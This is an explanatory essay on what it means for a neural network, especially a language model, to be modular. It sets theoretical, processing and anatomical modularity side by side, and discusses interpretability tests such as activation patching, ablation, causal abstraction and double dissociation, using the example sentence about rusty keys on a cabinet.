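# Theoretical, processing and anatomical modularity in neural networks, and which of them interpretability methods test

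## What does it mean to say that a neural network is modular?

In the loosest sense, a system is modular when its components each do a specialised job and depend on one another only to a limited degree. Engineers apply the term to machines and software, and biologists apply it to organisms. Cognitive scientists have argued for more than forty years about whether the mind is modular. More recently, researchers have asked the same question about artificial neural networks, especially large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

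Engineers don't design modules into most of these networks. They set up a uniform stack of layers and train it, and any division of labour comes from the training. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, since their designers supply separate subnetworks and a router that sends each word to a few of them. When something like a module appears in an ordinary network, training produced it. A brain's modules might exist only to save energy. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model is under no such metabolic pressure. Modules in one would therefore suggest that optimising for performance is enough to produce them. In an earlier case from vision, a network that learned to recognise both faces and objects split into two subnetworks, one for each, without being designed to.

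"This model has a syntax module" can be a claim about the theory of grammar, about how the model computes, or about where in the model something happens. Getting the sentence "The keys on the cabinet are rusty" right takes some syntax, because the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". It also takes some meaning, because keys can be rusty but not sleepy.

*Theoretical modularity* is the claim that the best description of what a system knows or does needs distinct sets of principles for distinct domains. For example, linguists state the rule for subject-verb agreement in terms of subjects, phrases and number, while an explanation of why "rusty" suits "keys" refers to iron and damp. Neither explanation uses the other's terms. If no single set of principles covers both equally well, syntax and meaning are theoretically modular. This does not establish how a speaker or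 a model uses the words in a sentence to choose the verb.

*Processing modularity* is the claim that the system carries out distinct functions by processes that someone could change or disrupt separately. One could then retrain a model to treat keys as made of chocolate without stopping it from writing "are". The strong version adds *encapsulation*, meaning that a process cannot use information held elsewhere in the system, even when that information would help. For example, if the text before our sentence has described a brand-new cabinet and a bunch of century-old keys, any mention of rust will probably concern the keys, which favours a plural verb. An encapsulated agreement process could not use this hint, because it would have only the words and the grammar to go on.

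*Anatomical modularity* is the claim that distinct functions depend on distinct physical parts. In a brain, the parts are pieces of tissue. In an artificial network, researchers have to choose what counts as a part, such as a neuron, and the choice matters more than it might seem. If grammar and meaning were anatomically modular at the level of neurons, removing one set of neurons would make the model write "The keys on the cabinet is" but still assign a higher probability to "rusty keys" than to "sleepy keys". Removing another set would eliminate that difference in probability but leave the model's grammar intact.

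None of these claims entails another. A laptop runs a spellchecker and a calculator on the same circuits, yet someone can update or delete either program without affecting the other. An enormous lookup table of acceptable sentences would conform to the rules of agreement and the facts about rust without having a separate process for either. Two regions might each specialise but exchange all their information at every step, which would make them anatomically distinct but far from encapsulated.

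Current papers switch between these senses, often within a clause. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) asks "whether syntactic and semantic processing occupy separable subspaces", a subspace being a set of directions in the space of a network's activations. "Syntactic" and "semantic" come from a theory of language, "processing" refers to computation, and "occupy" refers to location. The question is reasonable, but a positive answer would be evidence of anatomical modularity and would leave theoretical and processing modularity open.

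### Where the distinction comes from

In *The modularity of language*, the neurolinguist Yosef Grodzinsky (2012) reduces the modularity of language to three questions. Is there at least one grammatical principle distinct from the other things we know? Is there at least one algorithm that uses such principles and is distinct from our other algorithms? Is there at least one place in the brain that serves language and is distinct from other regions? These questions correspond to theoretical, processing and anatomical modularity, though Grodzinsky doesn't use those terms. He separates language from everything else, whereas the sentence about the keys requires separating syntax from meaning within language, but the questions carry over without much change.

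Other writers have made some of the same distinctions. In 2007, the philosopher Vincent Bergeron separated anatomical from functional modularity as two assumptions of cognitive science. *“Grammar box” in the brain* (2003), a short commentary, asks whether the linguist's partition of language into syntax, phonology (the sound system) and semantics has distinct neural correlates or exists only in the linguist's model. *Brain and Language*, a review of evidence that language areas serve several functions, quotes a similar list of disagreements: whether the components of grammar have their own modules, whether those modules have neural structures "solely dedicated" to them, and whether language as a whole uses different neural systems from the rest of cognition.

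Richard Samuels, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026), finds that "module" is ambiguous in a similar way to the older term "faculty". For two thousand years philosophers divided the mind into faculties such as memory, judgment and will, but they meant two different things by the word. Some meant a capacity, so that the faculty of memory is simply the ability to remember. Descartes tended to think of faculties this way. Others, such as the phrenologist Franz Joseph Gall, meant the structure on which the capacity depends.

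The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who gave the two most influential modern accounts of modularity, both called language a module but disagreed about what that meant. Fodor meant an input system, which takes in speech and delivers a parsed sentence to the rest of the mind. In *Two notions of modularity* (2017), Chomsky argues instead for a "central" system of grammatical representations, which is used in both speaking and understanding. Fodor held that central systems are exactly the ones that are not modular.

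As Fodor notes in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Chomsky liked to compare mental structures to hearts, limbs and wings, and spoke of "mental organs". Although these terms suggest anatomy, Allott and Smith, in *Chomsky and Fodor on Modularity* (2021), describe him as largely agnostic even about how the language faculty relates to processing, let alone to tissue. On one reading, which Samuels calls the competence view, a Chomskyan module is a capacity described by its own abstract principles, much as the ability to add can be described by the function that takes two numbers to their sum. Chomsky's case for modularity is then that language, arithmetic and vision follow quite different principles, which supports only theoretical modularity. On a second reading, a module is an innate body of mental representations, a sort of database. This reading makes a claim about what is in the head, but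 still not about where it is.

Evolutionary psychologists added another sense, in which a module is any system with a specific evolved function, whether or not it is encapsulated. In 2025, *Beyond modular and non-modular states* reported that consensus on the definition "remains elusive".

### Fodor's nine features

Most arguments about modules still start from a list that Fodor drew up in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised July 2025) explains each item, and the sorting in the last column follows from those explanations.

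| Feature | What it comes to | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system deals with a narrow range of subject matter | Neither process nor place |
| Mandatory operation | The right input switches it on, and it runs to the end | Processing |
| Limited central accessibility | Its intermediate steps are closed to consciousness and report | Processing |
| Fast processing | It takes about half a second or less | Processing |
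| Informational encapsulation | It uses only its input and its own store of information | Processing |
| "Shallow" outputs | It delivers cheap, general results ("dog", never "proton") | Mostly the content of the output |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has circumscribed circuitry, dedicated to it alone | Anatomy |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can impair it and spare other systems | Anatomy, with a foot in processing |
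| Characteristic development | It matures at its own pace and in its own order | Neither process nor place |

A system counts as a module in Fodor's sense if it has most of the nine properties to an appreciable degree, though some matter more than others. Encapsulation is close to essential, and it helps explain several of the rest. A process that uses little information can run quickly and with little computation. It also cannot take the organism's wishes into account, so it runs whether or not the organism wants it to. Encapsulation is a strict condition. Fodor's parser may use what the ear supplies and what its internal grammar contains, "and nothing else", so it cannot use what the listener knows about rust to parse the sentence about the keys.

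Two rows of the table need qualification. Domain specificity is different from theoretical modularity. A program that only computes income tax has a very narrow domain, but it follows the principles of ordinary arithmetic. The usual evidence for breakdown is a brain lesion, which has a location, but what fails is a function. Some patients lose complex syntax (agrammatism) and others lose complex semantics (jargon aphasia). This pattern directly shows only that one function can fail while another survives. Inferring that a function has its own dedicated tissue takes a further step because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, the same circuitry may serve several functions. Its definition of strong localisation therefore requires the circuitry to be limited in extent, though not necessarily all in one spot, and to do nothing else. A tight cluster of neurons that handled both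 agreement and rust would fail this test, although neurons scattered over twenty layers of a network could pass it.

Whether a process counts as encapsulated depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth say "ga" while they hear "ba" report hearing "da". The philosopher Jesse Prinz counted this as evidence against encapsulation, since vision seems to influence hearing. A defender can answer that speech perception is one system that takes input from both the eyes and the ears, and that it is still closed to everything else. Anyone who looks for an encapsulated process in a neural network also has to decide where the system's boundary lies before they can say whether the process is encapsulated.

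Only part of Fodor's list helps identify modules in a language model. An ordinary model sends every word through every layer, in the same number of steps, so mandatory operation and (in a sense) speed apply to everything it does and cannot set a module apart. Central accessibility, which Fodor explains in terms of consciousness, has no agreed counterpart. Development could mean the order in which abilities appear during training, but that would show when a function arose and little about how separate it is once training ends. That leaves encapsulation, breakdown, dedicated circuitry and, with the caveat above, domain specificity as the features that can distinguish a module.

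### Marr's levels are a near match

Theoretical, processing and anatomical modularity roughly correspond to the three levels at which an information-processing system can be explained, which the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. Van der Burght (2023) applies these levels to language: the computational level describes the goal of the processing, such as a parse tree; the algorithmic level describes the steps that reach it; and the implementational level describes how neurons carry out those steps. Coopmans and Zaccarella, in *Three conceptual clarifications about syntax and the brain* (2023), also set out the levels, as a guide for neuroscientists who want to test linguistic theories.

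The comparison with Marr's levels fails in a few places. Marr's levels are three ways of describing the same system, and every such system has all three descriptions, whether or not it is modular. One can ask at each level whether the system is modular, meaning whether its description at that level divides into separate parts. A system might divide in two at the computational level and stay in one piece at the other two, as the lookup table did.

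A grammar is not quite a computational-level theory in Marr's sense. Such a theory specifies what a process computes, such as a parse tree from a string of words. On Chomsky's view, parsing and speaking both draw on the grammar, though they have different inputs and outputs. The agreement rule, for example, is not specific to either task. Samuels therefore writes only that Chomsky's descriptions are "akin to" Marr's computational explanations.

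Marr's bottom level, physical implementation, is the hardest to apply to artificial networks. A language model runs on chips in a data centre, but it can move to different chips and keep the same neurons, weights and behaviour. A claim that a model has syntax neurons is therefore not about the chips. The "anatomy" of a network consists of variables in a program, which by Marr's standards are arguably closer to the algorithm than to the hardware. Researchers who ask whether a network is anatomically modular have to choose what counts as its anatomy, whereas in a brain the anatomy is the tissue.

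### The parts there are to pick from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to every possible next token. After "The keys on the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is".

At each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, several hundred in a small model and many thousands in a large one. This list is the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own results to it:

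stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

*Attention heads* move information between tokens. The model predicts the verb at "cabinet", but the information that the subject is plural is three words earlier, so one or more heads have to move it to "cabinet". The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector that is added back to the stream. In most designs, the MLP runs after the heads in the same layer have added their results.

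The entries of those matrices are the *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every sentence. The numbers the network computes from a particular sentence are its *activations*, and a *unit*, or neuron, is one coordinate of the activations. Some researchers use "neuron" only for coordinates inside the MLP, while others also use it for coordinates of a layer's output, so two papers about "neurons" may be about different things.

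Everything passes through a common stream, so a later component can in principle read whatever an earlier one wrote. The design therefore does not guarantee encapsulation. If facts about rust do not affect an agreement process, that is because of the weights learned in training.

A single unit seldom stands for a single thing. One reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. For example, the three features "plural", "metal" and "furniture" can share two units if their directions are arrows of length one, set 120 degrees apart on a plane whose axes are the two units. When only "plural" is active, reading along its arrow gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a function that turns negative numbers into zero will remove.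 When two features are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well as long as features seldom occur together. Because there are more features than units, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature. This is a problem for anatomical modularity, because a network could keep "plural" and "metal" nearly separate as directions and still have no unit dedicated to either.

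### How to take a part away

To find out what a part does, researchers interfere with it and observe how the network's behaviour changes. They usually start from *minimal pairs*, two inputs that differ in one respect and have different expected answers. A pair for syntax is "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", where the expected answers are "are" and "is". A pair for meaning could be "The keys on the cabinet are" and "The cats on the cabinet are", where the expected answers are "rusty" and "sleepy" and both subjects are plural. A convenient score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers.

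*Activation patching* uses such a pair in three runs. In the first, the model reads the "keys" version and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it reads the "key" version, which gives a baseline. In the third, it reads "key" again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one part, such as an attention head, with the stored one from "keys" and lets the computation continue. If the model now leans towards "are", that part carried information about number. Suppose the score for "are" over "is" was +3 on "keys" and −2 on "key", and the patch raises it from −2 to +1. The patch has restored three of the five points, or 60 per cent of the difference. The researcher can also patch the singular activation into the plural run. Patching from plural to singular shows whether the part can restore "are" by itself, while the reverse shows whether "are" survives without it.

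*Ablation* removes a part's contribution. The simplest way is to set the part's activation to zero. This can do harm unrelated to the part's function, even though it looks equivalent to a lesion.

A unit might have an activation of 5.2 when the subject is plural and 4.8 when it is singular, and a later unit might multiply this by a weight of 2, giving 10.4 or 9.6. Only the difference of 0.4 above or below 10 indicates whether the subject is singular or plural. The 10 is a constant, and training has adjusted the rest of the network to it. Zero ablation removes both the constant and the difference, so the later unit's input is about 10 below any value it had in training. This may disrupt whatever depends on that unit, including abilities that don't use grammatical number. Normalisation makes this worse because transformers rescale the residual stream before each component processes it, so removing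 one large constant also changes the size of all the other entries.

*Mean ablation* replaces the activation with its average over many inputs. In the example it sets the unit to 5, so the later unit still receives its 10 and loses only the information the ablated unit carried. This is usually a fairer test, but it depends on which inputs are averaged. A mean over only plural sentences would preserve the plural signal. The average can also be an unusual value for the unit. If a unit is always at either −4 or +4, about equally often, its mean is near zero, a value it never takes on a real sentence.

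*Patched ablation* replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input, so the new value is one that the part actually takes. Using a random sentence as the other input scrambles everything the part encodes. Using the other half of a minimal pair is much more selective, because the two activations should agree on whatever the sentences share, including cabinet and metal, and differ mainly in number. The drawback is that the network then encodes singular in one place and plural in the rest, a combination that no actual sentence would have produced.

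Even a clean ablation can lead one to underestimate what a part does. If a second head also fetches the plural from "keys", removing the first may change nothing, even though the first head supplied the plural before it was removed. When the ablation does break agreement, one still has to check that it hasn't broken everything else.

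## How could theoretical modularity be checked in a network?

Ablation and patching show the effects of changing part of a network. Theoretical modularity is a claim about descriptions, so testing for it requires first knowing what a modular description looks like.

A modular theory divides into sets of principles that each have their own vocabulary, as the agreement rule and the explanation of rust do. It should also be possible to revise one set without changing the others. Someone who learns that brass keys don't rust has to change their account of "rusty" but not the agreement rule.

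The two sets of principles may still interact, and it can be that only one depends on the other. In mainstream generative grammar, the tradition that Chomsky founded, syntax determines how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a phrase. The principles of meaning therefore refer to syntactic structure, although the principles of syntax don't refer to meaning. Other linguists hold that meanings can combine partly or wholly without syntax, a view that *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* favours.

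Some facts about language don't fit such a division. English speakers choose between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her". According to *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026), the choice depends on the verb, the length of the phrases, whether the recipient is alive, and whether the recipient or the thing given has already come up in the conversation. If all of grammar worked like this, a theory of syntax alone would omit most of what determines a sentence's form. Even subject-verb agreement can depend on meaning. British speakers, for example, often say "the committee are" when they are thinking of its members.

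The claim is also about the *best* description, roughly the one that covers the facts most accurately with the fewest and simplest principles. A map of active parts can't identify that description by itself. The same units may respond to plurals and to rust while carrying out two unrelated sets of principles, and different groups of units may apply one general principle to different words.

### What the brain evidence does and doesn't bear on

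Neuroscientists have had this argument about the human brain. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings*, scanned 49 people with fMRI, which tracks neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen. They first located each person's language network by comparing the reading of sentences with the reading of nonsense words. They then ran three kinds of experiment that earlier researchers had used to argue for specialised syntactic regions:

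- Participants read sentences containing a verb that was wrong either in meaning or in grammatical form.
- Participants read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure. A brain region responds less to what it has just processed, so a renewed response shows which change the region is sensitive to.
- Participants judged whether two sentences meant the same, when the sentences differed in one word or in structure.

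A region selective for syntax should respond more strongly to the syntactic condition. No region did so reliably, and several responded more strongly to word meaning. The researchers also used half of the data to find the small patches in each region whose responses most favored syntax. In the other half, those patches no longer favored syntax, apart from one small difference that would not be significant after correcting for the number of regions tested.

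*Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network* (Shain, Kean and colleagues, 2024), a later study with 75 participants, supports the same conclusion. It used twelve-word texts built from connected chunks of one to twelve words, some with real words and some with invented ones ("hisker and hisker cleeces"). If a region handled only syntax, its response should increase with chunk length, and by the same amount for real and invented words. The study found sensitivity to both syntax and meaning throughout the language network, and specialisation within it was mostly a matter of degree.

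These results are good evidence against large patches of cortex that handle syntax and ignore words, but weaker evidence about anything smaller. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI is too coarse to rule out syntax-selective cells or circuits, and that syntax might also depend on how regions interact. *Lexico-semantics obscures lexical syntax* (Matchin, 2023) makes the more basic objection that words are themselves syntactic objects. Replacing "The protestor quoted the leader" with "The striker cited the chief" changes three syntactic elements as well as three meanings, so even a purely syntactic region should respond.

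Some experimenters have tried to vary syntax while keeping meaning nearly fixed. Matar, Dirani and colleagues (2021), in *Left posterior temporal cortex is sensitive to syntax*, used an Arabic construction in which adding "the" to one word turns "a purple chair" into "The chair is purple", and adding it to both gives "the purple chair". Law and Pylkkänen (2021), in *Lists with and without Syntax*, put the same three nouns inside a sentence or a longer list, and found more brain activity after about a quarter of a second when the nouns were in a sentence. Both experiments show a response to syntax, but they don't show that the responding tissue is insensitive to meaning, which selectivity would require.

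Fedorenko and colleagues took their brain results to conflict with the theoretical view of syntax as an abstract computation that is insensitive to the units it combines. Coopmans and Zaccarella reply that this conflates two levels. The autonomy of syntax is the thesis that its basic elements and ways of combining them don't reduce entirely to meaning, frequency or anything else outside syntax. The classic evidence is Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which English speakers accept as grammatical although it is nonsense, while they reject the same words in reverse order. People probably judge a sensible sentence of the same form faster. That would show that meaning affects how people apply the rules, but the rules themselves would be unchanged. The thesis does not predict a brain area devoted to syntax, so failing to find one does not refute it.

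This seems logically right, and the history of research on the language network supports it, since researchers who study the same network disagree about the theory. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* treats semantics as an independent computational system, whereas *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* concludes that the network's core computation is composing meaning in a way that depends on syntax.

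But if this reply means that no pattern of brain activity could count against autonomy, defenders of autonomy need to say what could. Nastase and colleagues make this point and warn against using Marr's levels to shield symbolic theories from evidence. In their view, language models and brains both use a *population code*, in which a pattern across many units represents each word in context and each unit responds to a mixture of things. Syntactic and semantic relations are then both geometric relations in one space, and the same learning procedure produces both. They conclude that the field needs theories that don't separate the levels.

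They discuss almost the same sentence as ours, "the keys to the cabinet were missing". In their terms, a *rule* is a compact symbolic abstraction that extends beyond experience, and a *convention* is a complex statistical regularity that speakers pick up from experience. They argue that speakers and language models have learned a convention, not a rule, that verbs match their subjects.

The shared code is the less persuasive part of this argument. The laptop with a spellchecker and a calculator stores both as bits, but that doesn't show that spelling and arithmetic have common principles. A shared learning objective doesn't settle the question either. A network that learns to predict the next symbol in a file of chess games and weather reports has one objective, yet the best account of what it learned would presumably treat chess and weather separately. Examples like "gave her the book" are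 more persuasive because they concern the description itself. The dispute is therefore about whether a two-part description captures the network's behaviour as well as a unified one does. In an artificial network, researchers can also test how well each description captures behaviour under interference.

### Causal abstraction, step by step

The closest available test of theoretical modularity is *causal abstraction*, a formal account of when a simple algorithm is a correct simplification of a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it in *Causal Abstraction* as a common language for interpretability methods, including patching and ablation. The test usually has five steps.

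1. Write down a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others. For agreement, the subject noun fixes a variable *number*, and *number* fixes the verb.
2. Map each intermediate variable to a part of the network, such as a group of units or a set of directions in activation space.
3. Choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and patch the activation of the part mapped to *number* from the source into the base. In this setting, researchers call the patch an *interchange intervention*.
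4. Make the same swap in the high-level model, and work out which answer it now predicts.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and count how often the network's answer matches the prediction. The resulting percentage is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Patching lacks steps 1 and 4. It shows that a part affects the answer but does not compare that effect with what a particular theory predicts.

A variable need not correspond to a single unit. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that receives four numbers and decides whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. One hidden unit computes the first number minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. Both units are therefore zero when the first two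 numbers are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The variable "the first two are equal" corresponds to the pair of units, because neither unit alone is enough to determine it.

Researchers don't know in advance which part of a language model is the right one, so they search for it. *Distributed alignment search* learns a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between two inputs has the effect that the high-level model predicts. Researchers then score the result on input pairs they left out of the search. The rotation matters because, under superposition, the direction for "plural" will seldom line up with a single unit.

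The mapping step can also add an anatomical requirement. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without this showing where in the network each variable is. *Constructive* abstraction is stricter and gives every high-level variable its own block of low-level variables. Theoretical modularity requires only the agreement, so a test that also requires separate blocks is testing a stronger claim.

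### Two theories of the rusty keys

Suppose a network reads "The keys on the cabinet", or the same phrase with "key", "cats" or "cat" in place of "keys". It must then continue with "is rusty", "are rusty", "is sleepy" or "are sleepy".

The *separate* theory has two variables. *Number* determines the verb, and *plausibility* determines the adjective. Plausibility is whether the subject is the kind of thing that rusts or the kind that sleeps. The *merged* theory has one variable with four values, one for each continuation.

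If "keys" is the base and "cat" is the source, the separate theory predicts that swapping only *number* gives "is rusty" and swapping only *plausibility* gives "are sleepy". The merged theory has only one variable to swap, and it predicts that swapping it gives "is sleepy".

To make the scores easy to interpret, the base and source in this example always differ in the variable under test, and half of the pairs also differ in the other variable. A part that carries only number can then score 100 per cent on the number swap. A part that carries both number and plausibility will always get the verb right but get the adjective wrong in half of the pairs, so it will score 50 per cent. The scores below are invented.

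| What is swapped | Network A (invented) | Network B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 94% | 51% |
| Plausibility alone | 92% | 52% |
| The merged variable | 96% | 95% |

The merged theory scores well on both networks. This is almost guaranteed on Network A, because whenever the separate theory fits, combining its two parts gives a merged theory that also fits. A high score for the merged theory is therefore no evidence against the separate one. Network B's failure on the first two rows does favour the merged theory, but only to the extent that the search for separable parts was thorough.

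Network A's scores support the separate theory, but they mostly concern its variables, and theoretical modularity is about principles. A further test would check whether *number* follows the agreement rule, staying plural when "cabinet" becomes "cabinets" and when the keys are replaced with unfamiliar objects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as the gap between locating a circuit and confirming that it implements a general rule.

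Failing the test is harder to interpret than passing it. The enormous lookup table of sentences conforms to two separate sets of principles but has no intermediate variable to swap, so the theory that separates them would fail. This failure would show that the theory is wrong about how the table produces its answers. The theory could still be the best description of which sentences the table contains, which is how grammarians usually mean it.

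### When the map does the work

The test has a more serious weakness, which is that its result depends on what kinds of map the researcher allows in step 2.

Imagine a network that stores two quantities about the subject. The first is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The second is +1 for plural things that rust and singular things that sleep, and −1 for the other two combinations. Nothing in this network is a plausibility variable on its face. But multiplying the two quantities gives +1 for everything that rusts and −1 for everything that sleeps:

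| Subject | First quantity | Second quantity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| key | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| cats | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| cat | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A map that can multiply will recover separate variables for number and plausibility, but a linear map will recover only number, because no straight line separates plausible subjects from implausible ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the same method to translate one logic circuit into another with different intermediate variables, without losing information. So whether the separate theory is true of this network depends on whether multiplication is part of the network's description or the researcher added it.

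Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task if the map can be any reversible function. The inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and have, for every possible answer, some activation that produces that answer. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

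If every sentence produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the sentence and assign it whatever variables the theory requires. After a swap, the map can turn the result into an activation that makes the network output the required answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the result depends little on how the network computes its answers.

Their experiments support this, even for networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm being tested had a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, it reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. It also fitted two small trained models that had never learned the task. With linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the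 fully trained model, and during training it roughly tracked the model's ability at the task.

Philosophers met this problem when they tried to define what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Many first proposed a mapping from the system's physical states to computational ones, but a series of "triviality arguments" led many of them to think that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the question of which mappings to admit is best pursued in connection with generalisation and prediction. Experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues partly support this, since a map they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new sentences.

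Allowing only linear maps blocks the theorem, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information along directions, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. It also doesn't rule out every spurious fit. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how a linear map can make a normal network appear to obey the absurd theory that a subject's *gender* decides the number of the verb, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

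Suppose one direction in the network reads −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and later layers use it to choose the verb. Another direction, at right angles to it, reads −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and nothing downstream uses it. Now let the map pick out the diagonal between the two directions and swap the activation along that diagonal from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence. Both subjects are singular, so the sum of the two readings is −4 for "man" and +2 for "woman". The swap has to raise the sum by 6, and moving along the diagonal adds 3 to each reading. The number reading goes from −1 to +2, and the network writes "are". (The figures are invented.)

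Gender appears to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose it. The map links a direction that separates the inputs to a direction that steers the output. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search finds such links in subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps that are only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which an intervention works through a direction that is dormant on normal inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions the model normally ignores is not inherently wrong. That may be true if the goal is to control a model. Such an intervention is more of a problem when the goal is to choose between two theories of what the model does, because the map could create the link that makes a merged theory succeed.

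### What a simplicity criterion would have to count

For the test to be usable, the researcher should therefore fix the family of maps before seeing the scores, and test the chosen map on new nouns, adjectives and sentence frames. It would also help to run the same search for theories that are certainly false, such as the one about gender. If a false theory scores 90 per cent, a score of 92 per cent for the separate theory is little evidence for it. Researchers who train probes have long used such controls, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues extended the idea to causal abstraction in 2024.

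That still leaves the choice between a simple map with a lower score and a complex one with a higher score. One principled way to make it is *minimum description length*, the idea that the best theory is the one that lets us write down the data in the fewest bits. Applied to causal abstraction, the sum would be:

total length = length of the theory + length of the map + length of the list of errors

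This penalises trivial fits. A single direction in a stream of 1,000 numbers takes 1,000 numbers to specify, while a nonlinear map with many layers can take millions. If a map has memorised the test sentences, everything it memorised adds to its penalty.

The first term makes the claim of theoretical modularity precise. Suppose there are 500 kinds of subject, each with its own suitable adjective, and each kind can be singular or plural. The separate theory needs 2 entries for the verb and 500 for the adjectives, for a total of 502. A merged theory that lists every combination needs 1,000. If number and meaning interact in some cases, like "the committee are", the separate theory needs one more entry for each. It is still shorter as long as there are fewer than 498 such cases. On this measure, theoretical modularity is a matter of degree, and cases like "gave her the book" weaken it in proportion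 to their number.

Syntax could have its own set of principles, separate from word meanings, even if that set is very short. Fedorenko and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by Mollica and Piantadosi that all our syntactic knowledge takes only a small number of bits, whereas most of what we know about language concerns word meanings.

Description length is an incomplete criterion, though. It doesn't catch parasite features, because a misleading diagonal takes exactly as many numbers to write down as a direction that matches a real feature. It also depends on what one counts. Nastase and colleagues call language models a more parsimonious account of human language processing than the alternatives. That is plausible if one counts only the architecture and the training objective, which fit on a few pages, but much less plausible if one counts the billions of weights that training produces. A grammar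 describes what the network has learned, so it should be compared with another description of what the network has learned, not with the training recipe.

The lengths of the theories also depend on the language they are written in. The merged theory becomes shorter in a notation with a primitive symbol for "plural thing that rusts". For general-purpose languages this effect is limited, because translating between any two of them adds at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is. The separate theory's advantage in the example grows with the vocabulary, from 498 entries for 500 kinds of subject to 4,998 for 5,000, so a large enough vocabulary will outweigh any choice of notation. With four nouns and two adjectives, as in the test above, the notation could decide the result.

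## What would show that two processes in a network are separate?

A theory that separates number from plausibility could best describe what a network does even if a single process handles both. To test whether the processes are separate, researchers have to interfere with the network and see what changes together. They can damage it and look for abilities that fail independently. A more demanding test is to alter one process without destroying it and check that the other does not change. The most demanding test is whether a process does not use information that would have helped it.

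### Double dissociation

Suppose a network has two tasks. It chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys on the cabinet", and between "rusty" and "sleepy" after "The keys on the cabinet are". Guessing gives 50 per cent on both. A researcher removes one part of the network, tests it, restores the part and removes another, with these invented results:

| | Agreement | Plausibility |
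|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90% | 90% |
| Part 1 removed | 50% | 88% |
| Part 2 removed | 87% | 55% |

Removing part 1 reduces agreement accuracy to chance and hardly affects plausibility. This is a *single dissociation*, and by itself it may show only that agreement is the harder task. Perhaps both tasks rely on the same process, but agreement needs nearly all of it and plausibility needs only half. Moderate damage would then produce scores of 50 and 88. The equal scores before the damage don't rule this out. The network may have ranked "are" slightly above "is" and "rusty" far above "sleepy", and both answers count as correct until damage removes the narrow margin.

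The second lesion rules out this explanation, assuming that more damage never improves a score. If there were only one process, the lesion that damaged it more would lower both agreement and plausibility at least as much as the other lesion. But removing part 1 lowered agreement more than removing part 2 did, and lowered plausibility less.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out this argument in 1955, as Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010). If damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, vision may just be more vulnerable to damage there. Teuber also wanted a lesion elsewhere that impaired the ability to tell things apart by touch but not by sight, and called the combination "what is needed for conclusive proof".

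Neuropsychologists later used such a pair to revise a theory of memory. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. This fitted a patient known as HM, who could still repeat six digits after brain surgery but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. But another patient, KF, struggled to repeat even two digits and still learned new material normally, which the theory implied was impossible. The case shifted support towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

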